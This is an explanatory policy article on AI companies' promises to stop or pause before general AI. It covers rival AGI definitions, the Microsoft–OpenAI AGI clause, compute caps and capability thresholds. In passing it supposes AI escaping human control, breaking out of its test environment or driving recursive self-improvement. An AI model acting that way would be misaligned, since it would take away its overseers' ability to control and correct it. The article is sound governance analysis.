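# Promising to stop before artificial general intelligence without an agreed definition or test

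## What a promise to stop before general AI has to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though its exact meaning is disputed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies working towards it, and their leaders also warn that very capable systems could do great damage or escape human control. Some of these companies have therefore made stop commitments, which are promises to halt or hold back development once a named condition is met.

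A developer who says only "we will stop before AGI" has left most of the promise unspecified. Stopping could mean cancelling a training run or keeping a finished model off the market, which are very different actions.

### Where a developer could stop

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is built in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of data well. This can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. This turns a model that predicts data into one that can hold a conversation or write software. The developer tests the model throughout this process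 and more heavily at the end. The company then usually has its own staff use the model, including for research into the next one, which is called internal deployment. Finally, it releases the model to customers.

A developer can stop at any of these points. Before pre-training, there is no model to steal, misuse or test, so the developer has to forecast what the model would be able to do. After training, the developer can test the model, but by then it exists and the company's own engineers want to use it. A company that never releases a model may still have built AGI, and may be using it to build a successor. So a promise to stop *before* AGI has to apply to training, not just to release.

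Anthropic's arrangements in November 2026 show that a company can restrict each stage separately. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, held back general release of new frontier models, and made its researchers wait 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model to help build later ones, except for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants similar legal limits for all AI companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.

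### Stopping short and pausing

People often confuse a promise to stop short of AGI with a promise to pause. A developer that promises to stop short commits to never building AGI, or to not building it until society decides that it may. A promise to pause commits the developer to halting when its safeguards fall behind its models and resuming when they have caught up.

Campaigners have asked for both pauses and bans. In 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). A statement with hundreds of signatories, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in October 2025, went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely,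 and strong public support. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI, though SiliconANGLE described the statement as a call to suspend work on AGI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

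A promise to pause and a promise to stop short of AGI differ in who can end the halt. A pause ends when the developer's own engineers finish their work, so a company could have every safeguard ready on time and reach AGI without breaking its promise. A promise to stop short leaves the decision to someone other than the developer, and better engineering isn't enough by itself to end the halt.

A third policy is to slow down without halting. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, specifying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the biggest labs as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, but those endorsements did not commit any lab to stop at any point.

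### The parts of a stop commitment

Whichever promise a developer means to make, the text needs six things:

1. A trigger: the condition that obliges the developer to stop.
2. A test: the procedure for finding out whether that condition holds.
3. A decider: the person or body whose verdict counts.
4. An action: what stops, at which stage, and how soon.
5. A condition for resuming.
6. A cost for breaking the promise.

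Drafters tend to include a trigger, such as "when our model reaches AGI", but forget to include a test for whether it has been met. Without an accepted test, a developer can continue in good faith while many of its critics believe its model has already reached AGI.

Both the company and a regulator have drawbacks as the decider. The company's leaders have the most to lose from stopping, while leaving the decision to a regulator makes the promise depend entirely on that regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised the second problem in response to Amodei's legislative plan. Freedom Bunker reported his view that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei's first proposal in September was to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" inside each company. That helps, but their role is to verify,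 report and help assess, so someone else would still have to make the decision.

The promise has to say which stages of development will stop, for the reasons above. Stating the condition for resuming is just as important, because without one the developer can resume whenever it likes. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces only embarrassment.

A plan is weaker than a binding commitment. The forum post *AI companies' commitments* asks developers to explain their plans for various situations and to keep the two distinct. It also points out that, although people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a company can make its promise conditional on the danger. A company that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by promising to stop if it appears.

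A promise is credible only if other people can see when it is broken and keeping it will still be in the promisor's interest when the time comes.

A developer's interests change between making the promise and having to keep it. It makes the promise while stopping is hypothetical and requires no sacrifice, but has to keep it when it has a very valuable model, impatient investors and rivals close behind. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI likewise said that its pause in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

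Training runs are also hard to observe. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that they are "far easier to conceal than missile siloes", in a post that Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* discussed. The same post contained a conditional promise, which Gizmodo thought halfhearted. If systems for overseeing a global pause existed, Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Those conditions are sensible, since halting puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals halt too, and verification would expose any that cheated. But the wording only predicts what Anthropic would do, and the prediction depends on oversight systems that nobody had built.

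### From the OpenAI Charter to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early commitment to stop. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

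This is quite specific compared with later promises. The trigger includes a probability and a time limit, and the action is clear. But the Charter does not say who would estimate the odds or judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Readers could also easily miss that OpenAI would have stopped so that somebody else could finish building general AI.

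OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable for society, because the upside is so great. That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers might instead agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international organisation.

Anthropic took a different approach that September with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework (a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it requires). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Anthropic (2023) aimed its policy at catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have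 happened without it. Because AGI is not the trigger, a narrow model that was very good at designing pathogens could set off the policy, while a broadly capable but well-guarded model might not.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to comply with the safety procedures. Training could resume once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for the fourth level. It promised to write them before reaching the third, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

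The approach became an international pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish their own frameworks. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* reproduces the text, which commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would bring its risks below a set threshold. They also agreed to assess risks before and during training, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported. The pledge's weak point is that each company sets its own threshold, with input from what the UK government calls "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", and could set it so high that it would never have to stop.

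Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended commitments of this kind while conceding that they are often vague and thinly justified. He compared them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from. He argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, so companies should publish their commitments early and revise them often.

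Frequent revision improves a risk procedure but does not suit a trigger, because it lets the company rewrite its promise shortly before it would have to keep it. Anthropic dropped explicit references to pausing from version 3.0 of its policy, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared OpenAI's Charter with the principles the company published in April 2026 and found that the new principles do not mention the Charter's offer to step aside. In place of that offer, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he named no trigger for those periods.

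### The statements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both addressed the question on the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added in brackets after the last reason, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

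An earlier forum post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, had asked developers for a similar promise, to state their reasons for building AGI and stop if those reasons no longer held. Amodei made that promise for one reason out of three. Of the six parts, his sentence lacks a test, a condition for resuming and a penalty for breach. The trigger is a belief inside Anthropic, which is also the decider. Outsiders cannot observe a belief, and the company has strong commercial reasons not to change this one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

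OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" if the alternative is to build it "in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future". They called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. They also argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what its makers intended, might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That is an argument for a ceiling on capability in addition to safeguards, though the ceiling can rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow.

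OpenAI said more about triggers than Anthropic did. It proposed capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and said that moving past the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had set out the scheme eight days earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. The thresholds are also proposed for the whole industry, and OpenAI's statement does not name any that the company would observe alone.

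The statement also concerns superintelligence, which OpenAI's 2023 text on governance described as dramatically more capable than even AGI. A company could therefore keep this commitment to the letter and build AGI on the way. OpenAI does not seem to expect the condition to hold it back for long. *Ten years*, its essay on the company's first decade, called it "almost certain" that superintelligence would arrive within another ten years.

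Others want a halt now. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote that evening. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators do not know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose. If they are right, there is no reliable test for when a conditional promise to stop takes effect, and the developer would have to stop well before the danger point.

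Amodei's answer about authoritarian states addresses only part of this, because it is an argument against one country or company stopping alone. thezvi asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. His reply would show how much weight his other two reasons carry.

No leading developer appears to have publicly promised to stop before AGI. Such a pledge could exist, but it would fit poorly with the companies' stated aims. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Amodei rejects stopping in principle. The existing promises apply in cases of catastrophic risk, missing safeguards, or loss of control to something beyond AGI. Only the 2018 Charter includes AGI itself in its condition, and it refers to a competitor's AGI.

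## Choosing the stopping point: the rival definitions of general AI

A developer that explicitly promised to stop before AGI would have to define AGI. It would have had to stop in 2023 under some definitions, and could probably continue past 2040 under others.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has never had a settled meaning. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, cites a definition from a 1997 paper on international security. It required AI to be usable in almost any military or industrial operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* found that specialists in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics often understood the term differently. By the time that article appeared, Microsoft researchers had claimed to see "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4.

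### What each definition would count as arrival

OpenAI's Charter ties AGI to jobs by defining it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. It also questions whether anyone could measure this before the system was in real-world use.

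OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This version leaves out physical work and requires a system only to match people, rather than outperform them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists another OpenAI version, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". None of these definitions has much to do with how dangerous a system is.

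Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI systems by generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Narrow systems are built for one kind of task, while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is ranked against people. An Emerging system matches an unskilled person, a Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The paper classes the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso and ChatGPT as general but only Emerging because, as METR summarises the framework, it remained below the median skilled person in most domains.

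A drafter who uses the grid has to choose a row, and "We will stop before Competent AGI" is a much clearer promise than "we will stop before AGI". But Morris and colleagues only described what a good benchmark should look like and left others to build it. The company would therefore have to pick the tasks used to rank a system, and a model that reaches the median on one list could fall short on another.

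By July 2024, OpenAI had its own five-level scale, with AI able to do the work of an organisation at the top. Fortune (2024) pointed out that it was unclear where AGI fell on the scale. It might have been the fourth level, where AI helps with inventions, or somewhere beyond the fifth.

In *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They tested models on ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed, and each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored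 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from experience after its training.

A percentage score for general AI gives a drafter a number that rises before AGI arrives, so a company could promise to stop at 80%, for example. But a high total can hide a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model scoring 90% could still have a kind of amnesia. For a stop commitment, it is more worrying that a low total can hide a dangerous ability. A model with no hearing and a very poor memory might be excellent at hacking and still score well below the limit.

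METR's definition requires a system that could take over the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. A model that could answer any exam question but could not stay on task for more than two days would fail. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, sets a higher bar. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert in the survey gave 2050 as the date for this, assuming it happens this century.

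Forecasters like a demanding definition of AGI because nobody will argue about whether it has been met. But a stricter definition weakens a promise to stop before AGI. AI could outperform nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants, but not diplomats, and still not count as AGI. A company that had promised to stop before AGI could therefore automate nearly all office work first.

Other definitions are based on economic effects. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that the real test would be global GDP growing by 10% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. That would be hard to fake, but a company could not use it as a signal to stop before AGI, because the growth would appear only after companies had deployed the technology widely.

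### Is GPT-6 Astra general AI?

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Applied to the published evidence, the definitions disagree about it.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Met | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Undecidable | No agreed set of tasks for comparing it with the median skilled adult |
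| OpenAI's Charter | Undecidable | No agreed meaning of "most", and no published test that covers most paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Undecidable | No published score for Astra appears to exist |
| METR | Not met | OpenAI's research agents still often need help with tasks of a few hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not met | AI research is a non-physical occupation, and OpenAI calls its own system there an intern |
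| Nadella's growth test | Not met | World output is growing at nowhere near 10% a year |

The evidence for two of the "not met" verdicts comes from OpenAI. Three days after the release began, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that people still had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A system like that does not run months-long projects unaided or outperform nine in ten AI researchers. The figures describe OpenAI's research agents and may not all come from Astra, but OpenAI is unlikely to have withheld a much better research system.

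The arguments broke out over the "undecidable" verdicts. The business publication Expansión headlined a piece *AGI has arrived* (2026), but the piece also reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disputed that Astra was AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 test, which puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle environments, did not settle the matter, partly because Astra scored 62.7% when run with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data, and ARC-AGI-3 is about as close as any test comes to that definition. Yet the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

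### The contract that turned on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with a clause that depended on AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its access to that technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The clause didn't require anyone to stop building anything. The Decoder describes its purpose as keeping a potentially world-changing technology from landing solely with one profit-driven company. It is still the best evidence of how people treat the term when a lot of money depends on it, though much of the detail comes from press reports about confidential documents.

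Few people took the clause seriously at first. Windows Central reported that some Microsoft executives had doubts but agreed to the clause because Microsoft was lagging behind in AI.

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies added a test based on money, called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors could claim. The AI did not have to earn the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it could. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a reported total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors. The Decoder puts Microsoft's part at $92 billion at the time.

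A profit threshold is a poor test of AGI, even though it looks precise. Apple has earned close to $100 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones, so a company can make that much without AGI. A profit forecast also depends as much on prices and competitors as on the model's capability. The one real improvement was that Microsoft gained some say in deciding whether AGI had been reached.

By June 2025 the clause was holding up OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The plan needed Microsoft's approval, which Microsoft withheld because it wanted the clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, which Nadella called "AGI hype". Each man's estimate suited his company, since the arrival of AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations and end Microsoft's rights. Both may have been sincere, but without an agreed definition neither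 could show that the other was wrong.

OpenAI executives also reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. That would have narrowed "most economically valuable work" to a single occupation when doing so suited OpenAI. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but Windows Central thought the case might take a very long time. The companies discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have made the threshold more distant but no clearer.

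Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement in October 2025. It left Microsoft with roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Previously, as Fortune noted, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. The agreement also reduced the consequences of such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. A verified AGI would still end the revenue share, and it would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if it came before the end of 2030.

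The panel had serious weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the companies for publishing no clear definition, no criteria and no names. The panel could also only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it had nothing to verify if OpenAI didn't make one. That was tolerable in this contract because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. A developer that had promised to stop at AGI would have a strong incentive never to declare it, so a panel with the same powers might never meet.

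The partnership also included something closer to a stop commitment. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the old contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. The new agreement lifted that ban, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. The companies based this restriction on a quantity that engineers can measure.

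The panel never made a ruling. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was dead. The immediate cause was commercial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would violate their contract. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) noted that OpenAI no longer had a formal duty to announce whether it had reached AGI.

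OpenAI and Microsoft tried a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling for dates. Dates are easy to check, and they work well in a licensing deal, where both sides mainly want to know how long payments will last. They don't help a developer that wants to stop at a certain level of danger, because nobody knows when AI will reach that level.

### Does vagueness defeat a commitment?

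Several writers think that nothing should depend on the term "AGI". Toner argues that it was useful while AGI was far off, as a contrast with narrow systems that recognised postcodes or caught card fraud. She compares it to a cloud, which can mark a direction from a distance, but today's best systems are already inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Because AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, it could meet some definitions long before others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

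Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. They list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning alone. In their view, disagreements about AGI are often disagreements about values, such as which abilities are worth having, and technical work will not resolve those. They also say that underspecified concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. This is a serious problem for a promise to stop before AGI, because nobody can show that a company has broken it if no observation could show that a model is AGI.

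However, they criticize the use of AGI as a research goal and don't think contested concepts are worthless. They mention privacy, whose meaning people have long disputed even as courts enforce privacy law, and the view that this disagreement is healthy because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that even with a perfect definition, nothing in particular would happen on the day a system met it. Technology changes the economy as firms and institutions adopt it, which takes decades, so a business or government would not know from an announcement of AGI what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear weapons, where the first explosion was unmistakable.

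They are probably right about the economy, but a stop commitment is mostly meant for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A model that can run its developer's research, or break out of its test environment, matters from its first day, even if only the company uses it. AGI is still a poor trigger for stopping, because both abilities are narrower than AGI and could easily come before it.

A better answer to the complaint about vagueness comes from law. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers owe other people "reasonable care". No statute defines what that means in every situation, but people still adjust their behaviour to it because a court may later decide whether they met the standard.

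An inexact standard can bind someone if somebody else applies it, as the 1837 English case *Vaughan v Menlove* shows. Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said that he would chance it. It did catch fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. The judges rejected that standard because it would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held him instead to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man. "Prudent" is no more exact than "careful", but Menlove was not the one who decided whether he had been prudent.

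Judges who apply "reasonable care" also have many past decisions to guide them, while a panel ruling on AGI would have none. If its first case were a dispute over whether a particular model was AGI, the panel would be close to guessing, with billions of dollars at stake. It could build a record by ruling on every major model as it came out, starting with those that nearly everyone agrees fall short. By the time a hard case arrived, the developer and its critics would have a fair idea of how the panel reasoned.

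Timing is harder to fix, because a court usually judges care after the damage, and a verdict on AGI has to come beforehand. Drug regulation is a closer model. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration that there is "substantial evidence" the drug works, a phrase that leaves plenty to judgement. A stop commitment could likewise require the developer to persuade the panel, before training its next model, that the model will fall short of AGI. Under that rule, any one "undecidable" in the table above would have been enough to stop Astra, which is a lot to ask of a company that makes the promise voluntarily.

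A promise to stop is weak when its trigger is vague and the company judges for itself whether the trigger has been met. The company can shift from one definition to another without lying, and it can keep building for as long as it reaches no verdict. If outsiders object, it can truthfully reply that experts disagree. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when it leaves the person making it free to do as they please, and courts won't enforce such a promise. When a contract depends on one side's own satisfaction, American courts generally require that side's judgement to be at least honest, and in commercial matters often reasonable.

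Those rules only help somebody who has a contract. Microsoft had a contract, expensive lawyers and a veto over OpenAI's restructuring, and it still chose to negotiate away the clause rather than ask a judge what AGI meant. A member of the public who reads a promise on a company's website has far less power to enforce it.

A developer that insists on being its own judge should therefore replace AGI as the trigger with something that tracks the danger it fears and that others can check. Toner suggests several milestones more specific than AGI. One is fully automated AI research, which could set off very rapid further progress. Another is AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and so could operate without them. A promise to stop before AI can do all of a company's AI research covers less than a promise to stop before AGI, but it would be harder to evade because the company's own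 staff would know whether people were still doing the research.

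## Replacing general AI with something that can be measured

A developer that gives up on AGI as its trigger for stopping needs a proxy threshold, a level of some measurable quantity at which it agrees to stop. Ideally, the developer would know the quantity before training the model, outsiders could check it, and it would rise with the danger. No proposal so far meets all three conditions.

### Training compute

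Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An engineer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of weights in the network by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. The owner of the data centre can also roughly estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

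That makes compute attractive to legislators. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, and GPQA* gives the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above its threshold, while the order required developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in its law on frontier models later that year. All three measures impose duties on developers above a threshold, but none requires them to stop there.

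Treaty proposals set different ceilings on the computation used to train a model. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Most estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4 are higher. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would put the ceiling at 10^27, a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's limit.

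A fixed compute cap loosens over time, wherever it is set, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a model trained with *C* operations after *t* years will be as capable as one trained with *C* × *g*^*t* operations today. With a threefold gain each year, a cap of 10^25 operations will, after three years, allow a model that would take 27 times as many operations, or 2.7 × 10^26, to train today. The developer can obey the cap and still train a far more capable model. To keep the permitted capability constant, the cap would have to shrink threefold every year, reaching about 3.7 × 10^23 operations after three years.

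Nobody knows the rate well enough to write that schedule in advance. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020), OpenAI calculated that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that pace a cap loosens about fivefold in three years. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated a halving time of about eight months, which would loosen the cap 23-fold over the same period. A single invention can loosen it more than either rate implies. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a three-year-old Google translation system with 61 times less compute. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the cap would loosen 729-fold in three years.

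Compute caps also miss gains that don't come from larger training runs. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, autumn 2025) describes a year in which the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%. Over the same period, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely from training models to reason at length.

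A promise to stop should still include a limit on training compute, because a developer can know with some precision how much compute a model will use before training it. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that an international authority should inspect any project above a capability or compute threshold, and that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. It didn't say where the threshold should be.

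### Dangerous capabilities

Frontier safety frameworks use dangerous abilities, rather than general AI, as their thresholds. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's thresholds included helping a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. They also included fully automating the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones.

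These thresholds track the danger more closely than compute does, but a developer can apply them only once it has a model to test. The developer usually runs the tests too, and it chooses what outsiders see.

The wording also leaves a lot to judgement, since "help" could mean anything from summarising a textbook to troubleshooting a failed experiment. A drafter could replace it with a test score or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. But the best models are beginning to exceed the time horizons that evaluators' current tasks can measure.

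A company often has to argue from indirect evidence that its model is still below the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that its own earlier research showed how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

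METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated anyone's job. That speedup would not trigger a threshold such as "can replace an entry-level researcher".

### The speed of AI research

Anthropic has a separate threshold for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the 2025 version of its policy, it measured progress by effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more operations, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

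In September 2026 Anthropic found that it had not reached the twofold threshold. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR examined Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

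Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its line, though she did not present this as an official finding of METR, where she works. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her and traces how the estimated speed-up rose. Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model put it at 1.5 or more in September, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 after including newer models that Anthropic had not released.

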